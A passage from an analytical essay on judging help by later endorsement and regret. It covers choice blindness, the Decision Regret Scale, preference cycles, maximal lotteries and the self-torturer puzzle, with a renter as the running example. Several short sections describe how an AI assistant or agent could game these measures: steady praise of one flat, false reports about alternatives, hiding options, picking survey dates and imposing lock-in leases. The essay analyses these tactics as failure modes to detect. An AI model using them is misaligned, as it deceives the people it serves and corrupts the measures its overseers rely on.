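Whichever flat Dana has, an agency can make her likely to say yes by choosing which alternative she compares it with. Naming no alternative doesn't solve the problem, because Dana may think of one herself and the agency won't know which.

For services that people use every day, the question can cover a period instead of a single decision. For example, Stray and colleagues suggest a monthly review for recommender systems, and report that technology companies have used versions of it, called "the regret test". They also cite research in which many people said they watched more television than they endorsed in retrospect. They give no data on how well the monthly review works.

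Delaying the question gives the facts time to come out, as it does with satisfaction ratings, but the person's preferences may also change in the meantime. Sunstein describes an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, partly through learning and partly through a real change in preferences. If Dana rejects the help after a month and endorses it after a year, she may have found out that C has a quiet back room, or she may now care less about sleep. The judge can't tell which from a yes or no, and so needs to ask for her reasons on both dates.

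### Which of the person's judgements counts

Thaler and Sunstein's aim for nudges, to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", raises the same problem. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, asks whether the phrase refers to people's judgements before the nudge or after it.

Often it makes no difference whether we judge help by what the person wanted beforehand or by what they think afterwards. Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's retirement plan but never gets around to it. The university starts enrolling people automatically, and she is glad. Jonathan, by contrast, likes talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it, so his earlier and later judgements conflict.

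Sunstein's hardest cases are people who had no settled preference to begin with. Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with better cover. Thomas, who is seriously ill, will have an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and will decline if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein accepts that both will think themselves better off whichever way they are nudged. To decide which way to nudge them, he would investigate their welfare directly or look at what informed people actively choose. He still thinks the criterion is useful because it rules some nudges out. If an employer puts salads at the front of the cafeteria and the people who then choose salad don't like it, the nudge has failed.

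The exchange began with *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016), which argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their criterion. The first applies widely but no longer works as a rejection of paternalism. The second is more meaningful but applies only to the far smaller set of cases where people admit to a self-control problem and want help with it.

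Sunstein replied with a survey of about 200 people, 70% of whom agreed that they had a self-control issue. But the question opened with "Many people believe that they have an issue", which Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, calls a classic nudge. Sugden would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a button that let them lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week with it. Asking people whether they endorse past help also requires careful wording.

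Sugden's main objection is that a nudge changes the context in which a person judges, rather than replacing one stable preference with another, and the context can change again. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation, and shortly before it he reads a medical website that stresses the risks. He may now wish he had refused. Because his judgement depends on the context, we can't use it to decide in which context he should judge.

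This applies to endorsement in hindsight, since a follow-up interview is one more context. Part of Sunstein's position still holds. If a person rejects the help no matter how or when they are asked, it has failed, and if they always endorse it, that counts in its favour. But like Bernheim and Rangel's rule about choices, this standard can't settle whether the help succeeded when the answers conflict, as they do for Thomas and probably would for Dana.

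### Why later gladness can mislead

Even a stable and well-informed endorsement may not show that the help was right. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of deciding to work on her paper tonight instead of seeing a film, because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. This seems to be good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way, since she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because she would be better prepared to be a mother later and her life would go much better.

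The girl seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which is that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge then, you should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. In forming beliefs, we always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so we can treat our better-informed future selves as experts. But our preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love. The young mother's love for her child gives her a good reason to prefer that the child exists, a reason she doesn't have before conceiving.

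Harman's other main case is more controversial. Parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and are later glad they did, because they love the person their child has become. Harman thinks they chose wrongly, since she holds that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Howard doesn't accept that comparison, but the case of the teenager doesn't depend on it.

Measuring how strongly people endorse a decision wouldn't help. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad she had the child than she would have been if she had decided against it. This is because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision.

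The same could happen to Dana. Suppose the agent never mentioned the bar under flat C, and Dana later meets her partner there. She may then reasonably prefer having moved in, but that doesn't mean the agent was right to keep quiet about the bar.

Harman still thinks that being glad afterwards is usually evidence of a good choice. If she is glad she worked on her paper because the work went well, the same fact makes her glad and makes the choice right. Gladness is not evidence of a good choice if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

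Howard is more sceptical, arguing that gladness about one course of action is no evidence until we compare it with the alternative. If Harman had spent the evening with an old friend instead, she might have been just as glad. Howard's test therefore requires both that the person would reasonably be glad of the help and that they would reasonably have regretted going without it. The teenager's case fails the second requirement, because if she waits and has a child in her twenties, she will be glad of that. Howard adds that when people would be glad either way, we have to decide on other grounds, but the options aren't necessarily equally good.

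Howard designed the test for decisions that people make on behalf of others, especially their children, but it also suits a judge looking back. It compares the result with what would have happened otherwise. It is hard to know how Dana would have felt about a flat she never lived in. Howard suggests that parents listen to people who have had the relevant experience, and a judge could similarly ask tenants of A and B. But those tenants may have attachments of their own. Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) discusses the same worry about asking parents what parenthood is worth, since they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

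### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Howard takes an extreme case from the writer A. J. Liebling, a supposedly true story about one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns. As an old man, the clown blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. If endorsement were enough, breaking his legs would count as successful help.

Howard explains what is wrong using the philosopher Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences. When people's options shrink, they may unknowingly come to prefer something they can still have to what they have lost. From outside, this looks the same as making the best of a bad situation. The father therefore can't rely on his son's future approval. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, his son will be glad of that too, and nobody will have reason to suspect that this gladness is adaptive.

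Elster's account concerns how a preference formed, so a judge can apply it to Dana without ranking the flats. Suppose the agent misses the deadlines for A and B, and Dana soon starts saying she never liked either. If she has learned nothing new about them, her endorsement of C is weak evidence that the agent helped her.

But we can't dismiss every preference that help has produced. Some children whose parents make them take piano lessons come to value music. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient replace a philosophical belief with a new one and then approve of the treatment. Rawls thought the approval was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks its relevance depends on how it came about. If the treatment merely implanted the approval, it does little to justify the treatment. It counts for more if the patient has since developed values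 that give them independent reasons to approve. On this view, a judge should ask Dana why she endorses the help.

### How far endorsement follows the outcome

People can give reasons for choices they never made. In experiments on what they call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had been given. Dana would notice if she had the wrong flat, and she cares more about her flat than about a stranger's face. But her fluent explanation of why C suits her may still not be the reason she took it.

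Making a choice may also change what people like. In the standard experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that this would happen even if choosing had no effect on what people like.

Suppose 100 renters each rate flats A and B at 6 out of 10. Ratings vary a little by chance, and each renter's true liking is 6.5 for one flat and 5.5 for the other. They choose the one they like more, and their second ratings average 6.5 for the chosen flat and 5.5 for the rejected one. The averages now differ by one point although nobody's liking has changed, because the renters' choices revealed a difference that was missing from their first ratings.

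One remedy is to have a second group rate the flats twice before choosing. If we sort their ratings by what they later choose, the same one-point gap appears. If the gap is 1.4 points among people who chose between the two ratings, choosing accounts for only 0.4. Experiments with this kind of control have generally still found an effect. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by giving people the face they had rejected. Those people became more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again. Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't fit this result, because the experimenter had decided which face counted as chosen.

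According to Kanwal and Tran, research suggests that choices change preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If so, endorsement is least reliable for close decisions, such as Dana's choice among the three flats. It should be more reliable when she compares any of them with the damp basement.

An agency with many clients could measure how much endorsement depends on the outcome. Suppose it randomly assigns flats like A to 100 renters and flats like C to another 100, and a year later asks each renter whether they would rather have had the other kind. If living in a flat didn't affect the answers, the share content with A and the share content with C would add up to about 100%, because nobody can prefer each to the other. If 85% of each group are content instead, then, leaving sampling error aside, at least 70% of renters would have endorsed whichever flat they got (85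 + 85 − 100 = 70). Some of them may have discovered good things about the place they lived in, but the agency still can't cite its 85% as evidence that it gave anyone the right flat.

### Winning endorsement without better help

Persuasion can raise endorsement long after the help is over. Harman imagines taking a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with them. She also imagines going on an expedition where misleading evidence would convince her she had made an important discovery. She would be glad afterwards in both cases. An AI assistant that talks to Dana every day could have a milder effect of the same kind by praising C's kitchen whenever she mentions cooking.

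A system could satisfy Kanwal and Tran's endorsement rule by changing the final preferences the person uses to judge its help, so they combine the rule with others. One limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Another forbids it from worsening the factual errors on which those preferences depend. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran note that for an educational system it might be a human tutor instead of no intervention.

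False accounts of the alternatives are harder for the person to detect. Dana knows C from living there, but she knows A only from what people tell her. If the agent falsely says that A's boiler failed in January, she may think better of C and of the agent, and a judge who checks only the facts about C will find nothing wrong. An independent person should therefore describe the alternatives to her. Even a true story about the boiler can mislead her, because the agent deserves no credit for steering her away from A if nobody could have foreseen the failure.

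An agency can also choose when to ask. Suppose 80% of its tenants endorse the help in June, but only 50% do in January, when the heating bills arrive. The agency could survey them in June and truthfully report 80% endorsement. It could also wait until most tenants have made friends in the building, when their attachments would count in its favour. To avoid picking a favourable date, it should fix several survey dates before the help begins, include tenants who have moved out, and publish every result. These steps don't settle what to conclude about Dana if she endorses the help in June and rejects it in January.

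## Regret as a sign that help failed

A judge could look for regret rather than approval, and count the help as failed if Dana wishes she had something else. But regret has three meanings, and one of them doesn't apply to someone without a utility function.

### Three meanings of regret

Felt regret is the painful thought that another available option would have been better. Dana feels it when she lies awake above the bar, thinking about flat B.

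In decision theory and machine learning, regret is a number, and nobody has to feel anything:

regret = highest utility of any available option − utility of the option received

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies this formula to apps that suggest places to go. It defines an outing's utility as the benefit of being there minus the cost of the trip. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to a diner and costs 3 to reach, while a nearby café is worth 7 and costs 1. An app that sends the diner to the restaurant delivers a utility of 5 when 6 was available, so the regret is 1. If the diner would otherwise have stayed at home with a utility of 2, the app still helped. When software makes the same kind of choice many times, researchers add up the regret over all the rounds.

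Nobody can calculate this for Dana, who has no utilities to subtract. Uğurel and Yabe could because they tested their method on simulated travellers whose utilities they had programmed.

Comparative regret is the fact that, at the time of judging, the person prefers some option that was available to the one received. If S is the set of options that were available and x is the one received, then

comparative regret exists at time t if the person prefers some y in S to x at time t

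Identifying comparative regret takes only one present preference. Dana has it if she lives in C, looks again at the details of B and would now rather have B. The definition is yes-or-no and doesn't measure how much worse C is. Regret also doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, because someone with a preference cycle may prefer another option whatever they get.

Felt and comparative regret can occur separately. Dana may prefer B without being upset about it. Or she may agonize over a fourth flat she thinks she could have had, even though somebody had rented it before she started looking.

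### How expecting regret can produce a preference cycle

People can also take regret into account before they choose. In the early 1980s David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, built theories of choice on this idea. In regret theory, people compare two options by imagining, for each situation that could arise, how they would feel about having picked one instead of the other, rather than valuing each option on its own.

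Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, study a general version. When the same uncertain event decides how both options turn out, a person prefers x to y if

Σ P(s) × g(u(x in s) − u(y in s)) > 0

The sum is over the possible situations s, P(s) is the probability of each, and u is the utility of the outcome. The function g turns a gap in utility into relief or regret, and equal gaps in opposite directions cancel. If g is proportional to the gap, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. To account for a well-known set of choices that expected utility can't explain, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan need g to grow faster than the gap, so that one large gap outweighs two gaps half its size.

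That is enough to produce a cycle. Suppose Dana's employer will send her to one of three offices, each equally likely, and the flats have these invented utilities:

| Flat | North office | Central office | South office |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a utility gap of 1 counts as 1 and a gap of 2 counts as 4. Compared with flat B, flat A is worse by 1 if Dana goes north, worse by 1 if she goes to the central office, and better by 2 if she goes south. The total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 in A's favour, so she chooses A over B. The same calculation favours B over C and C over A, so her preferences form a cycle even though all three flats have an average utility of 2.

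Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that one family of functions for g, built from exponentials, avoids cycles when the options' outcomes are independent. These functions wouldn't help here, because a single decision by her employer determines the value of all three flats.

This version of Dana is easier to help than the one who already knows every relevant fact and still has a cycle. Once she learns that she is going south, A is worth 3, C is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so a judge can subtract utilities. A cycle in choices made under uncertainty therefore doesn't rule out a utility function for the results. But a helper couldn't tell from her choices alone which version of Dana they were dealing with.

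### The Decision Regret Scale

Health researchers usually measure regret with a questionnaire introduced in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003). Patients rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): the decision was right, they regret it, they would make the same choice again, it did them a lot of harm, and it was wise.

Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) describe the scoring in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*. The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer and multiplies by 25, reverses the scores for the statements about regret and harm, and averages all five. The result ranges from 0 (no regret) to 100.

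Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients who faced different decisions. Its internal consistency, a measure of how closely the answers to the five statements agree, was between 0.81 and 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. Patients with higher regret scores were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflict over it (0.31 to 0.52). They also tended to have a lower quality of life, but this correlation was weaker (about −0.26).

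According to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*, the validation didn't check whether the same patient would get a similar score on another day, which matters for Dana. Answers to the different statements aren't always closely related, either. In a sample of lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, internal consistency was only 0.401.

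The score also mixes different attitudes. Only one statement mentions regret. The statement about making the same choice again is closest to comparative regret, those about a right and a wise decision are closer to endorsement, and the one about harm concerns the result. Suppose Dana, living in C, agrees that her decision was right and wise, disagrees that she regrets it, and strongly disagrees that it harmed her. She scores 20 if she has A in mind and so agrees that she would choose C again, but 30 if she has B in mind and so disagrees.

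Becerra-Perez and colleagues suggested cut-offs that make 20 mild regret and 30 moderate or severe, so Dana's category depends on which flat she happens to think of. These cut-offs aren't standard. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, a study of men who had their prostate removed, treats any score of 10 or more as high.

### What patients' regret depends on

*Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer* (Wilding, Downing and colleagues, 2020) reports the scale's largest test on prostate cancer patients, a postal survey of 17,193 men in the United Kingdom. The men were 18 to 42 months past diagnosis, and their cancer had not spread to other parts of the body. Such men can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy, hormone treatment and monitoring, which have different side effects. Of those surveyed, 36.6% had no regret, 43.3%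 had mild regret and 20.0% had moderate or severe regret.

Regret went with side effects, but also with how far the men thought their doctors had considered their views. These are the shares with moderate or severe regret:

| Were the man's views taken into account? | No or small problems with urinary, bowel or sexual function | At least one moderate or big problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Definitely | 7.7% | 17.1% |
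| To some extent, or not at all | 29.2% | 51.1% |

Men who had a serious side effect but felt fully involved had less regret than men who had no side effects but felt less involved. This suggests that the men's answers on the scale reflected both how well the treatment had turned out and how the doctors had treated them.

The survey can't establish that involving patients prevents regret. The men answered every question at the same time, so those unhappy with the result may have remembered the consultation as worse than it was. Nobody asked them how involved they had wanted to be. About 61% of the men contacted returned the survey, and roughly a quarter of those eligible for this analysis didn't complete the regret scale. Wilding and colleagues also point out that some men with more advanced disease may have had no choice, in which case any regret would be about the treatment rather than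 the decision.

The prostatectomy study gives a clearer example of what regret can fail to reflect. A year after surgery, the 124 men with high regret had worse urinary and sexual symptoms than the 277 with low regret, but signs of the cancer's return were about equally common in both groups, at 6% to 7%. A man notices incontinence every day, but a slightly higher chance of recurrence is hard to feel. If a surgeon improved the odds of a cure but caused more side effects, regret scores might reflect only the side effects.

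Comparing regret between services is risky too, because the scores depend partly on which decision people are asked about. Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2025), in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, found scores above 25 in half of 1,373 Canadians, compared with a fifth of the British prostate patients, but they had asked the Canadians about the most difficult decision in their pain care. An agency that asked its tenants about their hardest choice would also find more regret than one that asked about their most recent one.

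### Regret over acting and not acting

People's regret over a bad result also depends on whether it came from something they did. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each end up $1,200 worse off than they might have been. Mr Paul considered switching to the better shares but didn't, while Mr George owned the better shares and switched out of them. When asked who feels more regret, 92% of people said Mr George.

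People looking back on their lives tend to regret what they didn't do more than what they did, as Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*. They telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and 75% said they regretted inactions more than actions. People may have more inactions to regret, so Gilovich and Medvec asked another 30 adults to compare their single biggest regret of each kind, and 70% regretted the inaction more. In a further study, 77 people described 213 regrets in their own words, and of those that concerned an action or an inaction, 63% were inactions. Eleven were about not pursuing an interest, while nobody regretted time spent on a hobby, even one they had since given up.

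Gilovich and Medvec reconciled the two patterns by proposing that people regret actions more at first and inactions more in the long run. They tested this by asking people about their regrets from recent events and from their whole lives. According to the website Silicon Canals, 53% of the 32 participants regretted an action most when they thought of recent events, compared with 16% when they thought of their whole lives.

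That is a small sample, and later results are mixed. According to *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Yeung and Feldman tried to replicate the pattern in 2022. They found weaker versions of it in three studies but didn't find it in the one about people's own recent and lifetime regrets. Richardson and Gilovich (2023) tried again in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. Silicon Canals reports that their 2,600 participants' regrets shifted towards inactions over the longer period, though inactions didn't clearly dominate lifetime regrets.

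Old inactions may also no longer hurt. In *Varieties of regret*, Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman examined Kahneman's objection that regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. They found that regretted actions mainly bring up "hot" emotions such as anger. If Dana feels wistful ten years later about the flat she never took, she may have comparative regret with little of the pain that defines felt regret.

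The date of the survey matters again for a judge. Suppose one agent persuades Dana to move and another persuades her to stay, and both turn out to be wrong. The first agent will probably look worse in a survey after a month, but the second may look worse after ten years.

### Why low regret is weak evidence of success

People can't regret missing a better option they don't know about. For example, the shopper whom a chatbot misled into overpaying for a dishwasher had no reason to feel regret. To detect comparative regret, a judge has to find out what other options were available and tell the person about them.

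People may also put a bad result down to luck. Gilovich and Medvec found that only 10 of 213 regrets concerned events outside the person's control, and concluded that a sense of responsibility is central to regret. If the agent forgets to send Dana's application for A and tells her that the landlord withdrew A, she may be disappointed without regretting anything she did. In the prostate survey, the men who felt ignored had the most regret, which doesn't support the idea that helpers can lower regret by taking decisions away from people.

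People may also seem content because they can't change course. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert studied this with photography students, who each chose one of their own prints to keep and gave up another. Some could swap the prints later and others couldn't. Those who couldn't swap came to like their print more, although being final didn't make it a better print. People didn't foresee this effect, and they generally preferred to keep the chance to change their minds. Liking a print isn't the same as having no regret, and a print matters much less than a home, but the experiment is a reason to be careful when someone with no way out seems content.

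### Lowering regret without helping more

An agent can lower measured regret by hiding alternatives. Suppose an agency puts 100 people with Dana's preferences into C and later asks whether they would rather have had another flat. At her usual rates, about 40 say yes if they know only about A, and at least 70 do if they also know about B. Hiding B lowers the agency's measured regret by 30 points or more without improving anyone's home. An outsider can still find the comparative regret by listing the flats that were on the market and asking again.

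Hiding a rejected option doesn't always reduce the regret a person feels. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes research suggesting that people may feel less regret when they can see what they turned down than when it remains unknown. If Dana never saw the inside of B, she can imagine it as perfect. An agent trying to minimize her regret would do better to hide B's existence from her or show her its worst room.

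Making choices final is a subtler method. An agent could steer Dana into a two-year lease that she can't end early, expecting her to stop comparing flats once she can't move. If she then enjoys C more, it isn't obvious that this is gaming, because she does feel better. But the agent has also made her unable to leave if C turns out badly. A judge can ask whether she knew about a flexible lease and chose the fixed one, perhaps because she wanted to stop looking. If the agent never offered her the choice, her lack of regret shouldn't count in its favour.

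The safest way to avoid early regret may be to do nothing that anyone notices. Suppose an agent could move 100 tenants to new flats, which 80 of them would prefer to their old ones. The other 20 would prefer their old flats, and 15 of them would regret moving. If the agent leaves everyone where they are, 80 people miss a flat they would have preferred, but only 10 of them find out and regret it. Doing nothing therefore causes less felt regret than moving everyone (10 people instead of 15) but more comparative regret (80 people instead of 20).

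Uğurel and Yabe's simulation shows a related problem, even though the researchers knew the utilities exactly. Their app withheld a suggestion when the traveller's expected regret was above a limit. The average utility of a trip was 0.242 with a loose limit and 0.089 with no limit. When they tightened the limit, the app withheld more suggestions, travellers fell back on their own choices, and average utility dropped. An app that never suggests anything would cause no regret over its suggestions. To catch this problem in a real service, a judge has to survey both the people the service helped and those it left alone, and tell both groups what they could have had.

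## When every option will be regretted

A judge who counts all comparative regret as failure will blame some helpers who could not have done better. Whichever of the three flats Dana has, she usually prefers one of the others. To judge her agent fairly, we need to know how much of her regret anyone could have avoided.

### Why some regret is unavoidable

Suppose that for every option x in a set S, the person prefers some other option y in S to x. Then they will have comparative regret whichever option they receive, meaning that S contains another option they would rather have. The proof uses only the person's preferences at the time of judging, whereas the regret theory that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan study starts from utilities.

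If S is finite, this can happen only when the preferences contain a cycle. When the person prefers some other option to each one, we can keep moving from an option to one she prefers. The new options eventually run out, so some move must lead back to an earlier option, which completes a cycle. But a cycle doesn't always make regret unavoidable. A renter whose cycle covers only three bad flats out of 20 can take the flat she likes best and have no comparative regret.

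Dana's preferences vary, so we need to work with chances. At her usual rates, they are:

| Flat Dana has | Chance she prefers A | Chance she prefers B | Chance she prefers C | Strongest rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | – | 20% | 60% | C (60%) |
| B | 80% | – | 30% | A (80%) |
| C | 40% | 70% | – | B (70%) |

If we measure comparative regret by the chance that she prefers the strongest rival, the regret floor is the lowest figure in the last column:

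regret floor = the minimum over x of [the maximum over y of P(y over x)] = 60%

An agent who finds her flat A has reached the floor, even though she would rather have C more often than not.

The strongest rival may not account for all her regret, because she may sometimes prefer B to A without preferring C to A. The chance that she prefers at least one other flat to A is therefore between 60% and 80%. It is exactly 60% if her preferences are cyclic only 10% of the time, the least that her choice rates allow. She would then rank the flats A > B > C 40% of the time, C > A > B 30% and B > C > A 20%.

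### Choosing a flat by lot

If every flat loses to another, the agent could draw lots. Voting theorists have a way to do this, the maximal lottery, for elections in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) defines it using margins. The margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. Checking it against each single option is enough, because its margin against any other lottery is an average of those margins.

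Such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each name an option and the loser pays the winner the margin between the two options, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a way of randomising that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. There is almost always only one such lottery, and if some option beats every other head to head, the lottery picks it with certainty.

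For Dana, we can use her choice rates in place of votes. A's margin over B is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, B's margin over C is 0.4, and C's margin over A is 0.2. Let a, b and c be the chances of drawing each flat, and look for a draw that exactly breaks even:

- against A: 0.2c − 0.6b = 0, so c = 3b
- against B: 0.6a − 0.4c = 0, so a = 2b

The chances must add up to 1, so the draw gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. The draw also breaks even against C, since 0.4 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.

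C gets the largest chance, even though A has the least regret, because C is the only flat that beats A. A beats B so heavily that Dana would prefer A to any draw that didn't give C a large chance.

Before the draw, Dana has no reason to insist on a particular flat. If she compares A with the flat she will draw, there is a 1/3 chance that she draws A itself, which is a tie and counts as half. She prefers A to B 80% of the time and A to C 40% of the time. The chance that she prefers A to the draw is therefore 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B and for C.

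After the draw, she has a particular flat and can compare it with its strongest rival. Her expected regret is then

1/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 70% ≈ 68%

This is worse than the 60% she would have had if the agent had chosen A. No other lottery would do better than 60% either, because an average of 60%, 80% and 70% can't be lower than 60%.

The two results differ because the rival flat is named at different times. Before the draw, anyone who thinks Dana would be better off with a particular flat has to name it without knowing which one she will get. Afterwards, they can name B if she drew C, and C if she drew A. Comparative regret concerns the flat she received, so a judge who uses it should prefer A to the lottery. A judge who asks whether the agent's procedure was biased towards any flat could reasonably prefer the lottery. If Dana draws C, she would probably swap it for B, but she is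 equally likely to prefer keeping C or drawing again.

### Whether a method for voters suits one person

The mathematics allows the method to be used for one person. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, points out that social choice theory assumes individuals have complete and transitive preferences, which decades of experiments have put in doubt. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries don't need this assumption. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that one person weighing the attributes of risky options can end up in the same kind of cycle as an electorate. Dana compares flats in much the same way, by counting which one is better on rent, commute and space.

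Some of the properties that recommend maximal lotteries for elections are also useful here. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only method in their framework to meet two conditions. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. For Dana, if her weekday answers and her weekend answers both support the same draw, all her answers together should support it. The second condition implies that adding variants of one option doesn't change the other options' chances, so an agent couldn't make C's building more likely to win by listing five identical flats in it.

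That protection can fail for two flats in the same building, because they are rarely identical. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that adding nearly identical options can still change the lottery, however small the differences.

The main difficulty is that the case for drawing lots is partly about fairness between people. Voters who always lose have a complaint, and a lottery gives them a chance of winning. Nobody owes that kind of fairness to Dana's wish for a low rent, because she is the only person affected, and she has to live with whatever the lottery picks.

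Whether a decision is repeated also matters. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries suit frequent, small decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, because the results even out. Halpern and colleagues discuss using lotteries to train chatbots on the judgements of people who disagree. A chatbot answers similar questions many times, so it can give different answers in proportion to those judgements. Dana is renting only one flat, so the results of a lottery would not even out.

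Brandl and colleagues also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of time. Dana could spend four months of the year in A, two in B and six in C. But if the agent fixes the dates in advance, she will still prefer the strongest rival about 68% of the time on average. To reduce her regret, the agent would have to time the moves according to her preferences.

### Preferences that shift from day to day

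Regret can also be unavoidable even when a person's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an assistant reserves a desk for Dana at work. On 70% of days she prefers desk x, in a quiet room, and on 30% she prefers desk y, near her colleagues. If the reservation is final, she will regret it on 30% of days with desk x and on 70% with desk y, so choosing desk x minimizes how often she has regrets but doesn't eliminate them.

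If she can change desks every morning without disruption, she need not regret anything, provided she can tell in the morning which desk she will prefer that day. If changing is disruptive, the benefit depends on how often her preference shifts. Suppose she works 250 days a year and each change spoils one working day. If she prefers y throughout the winter and x for the rest of the year, she spoils two days to avoid regret on 75. But if her preference each day is independent of the day before, it will differ from the previous day's 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). She would then spoil about 105 days to avoid regret on 75, so she would do better to stay at x.

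This comparison counts days and needs no utility function, but it treats every day as equally important. A judge must also decide which options were available on a day when changing took effort. If Dana would like to be at y but not enough to carry her monitor there, she wants y without the carrying. Nobody offered her that, so by the definition she has no comparative regret. The assistant may still deserve some blame if it could have found her a desk that was easier to leave.

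Reversibility helps less when preferences are truly cyclic. Suppose Dana could move between the three flats every day at no cost, and her preferences are cyclic only a tenth of the time. The rest of the time, she could always be in the flat she ranked first. During the cyclic tenth, she would prefer another flat however often she swapped, so her regret floor would fall from 60% to 10%. The floor for Jim's adviser, who has a transitive ranking every day and wants the nearest meeting place, would fall from 67% to zero.

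A lease with two months' notice helps Dana only if her preference lasts longer than two months. The flexibility might also reduce her comparative regret but leave her less content, since the photography students who couldn't swap their prints came to like them more.

### When every step seems worth taking

A person may make a series of choices that can't be reversed. The philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that runs an electric current through their body. Its dial goes from 0 to 1,000, and they can never turn it down. Each week they may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000. They can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but the highest settings are agonising.

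The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but would give back all the money to return from 1,000 to 0. For every setting there is another they prefer, so they will feel comparative regret wherever they stop. A helper who asked each week whether to turn the dial up, and did as the person said, would lead them into agony with their consent at every step.

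Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that we should judge the series as a whole. They compare it to writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and at many moments the writer would rather do something else, but a writer who always did something else would never finish. Similarly, the self-torturer wants to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain, and no single turn of the dial determines whether they succeed at either.

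On this view, the only requirement on a person with such aims is to act over time in a way that achieves them acceptably. At any particular moment, they may do something that serves the longer aim even if they would prefer something else considering that moment alone. The self-torturer must therefore stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, and may stop at setting 15 even though they prefer 16. A writer who once put down the newspaper to work may realise later that reading one more article would have done no harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the writer is unlikely to regret the decision, and that this lack of regret isn't irrational.

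This also explains why the same offer can be good in isolation and bad as part of a series. In one of their examples, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't notice. He may take the money, because nobody is going to offer him another injection. Similarly, an agent might offer Dana a flat that is $5 a month cheaper but one minute further from work. That could be good help once, but after 100 such swaps she would be travelling an extra 200 minutes a day to save $500 a month, and a judge who looked at each swap separately would have counted every one as a success.

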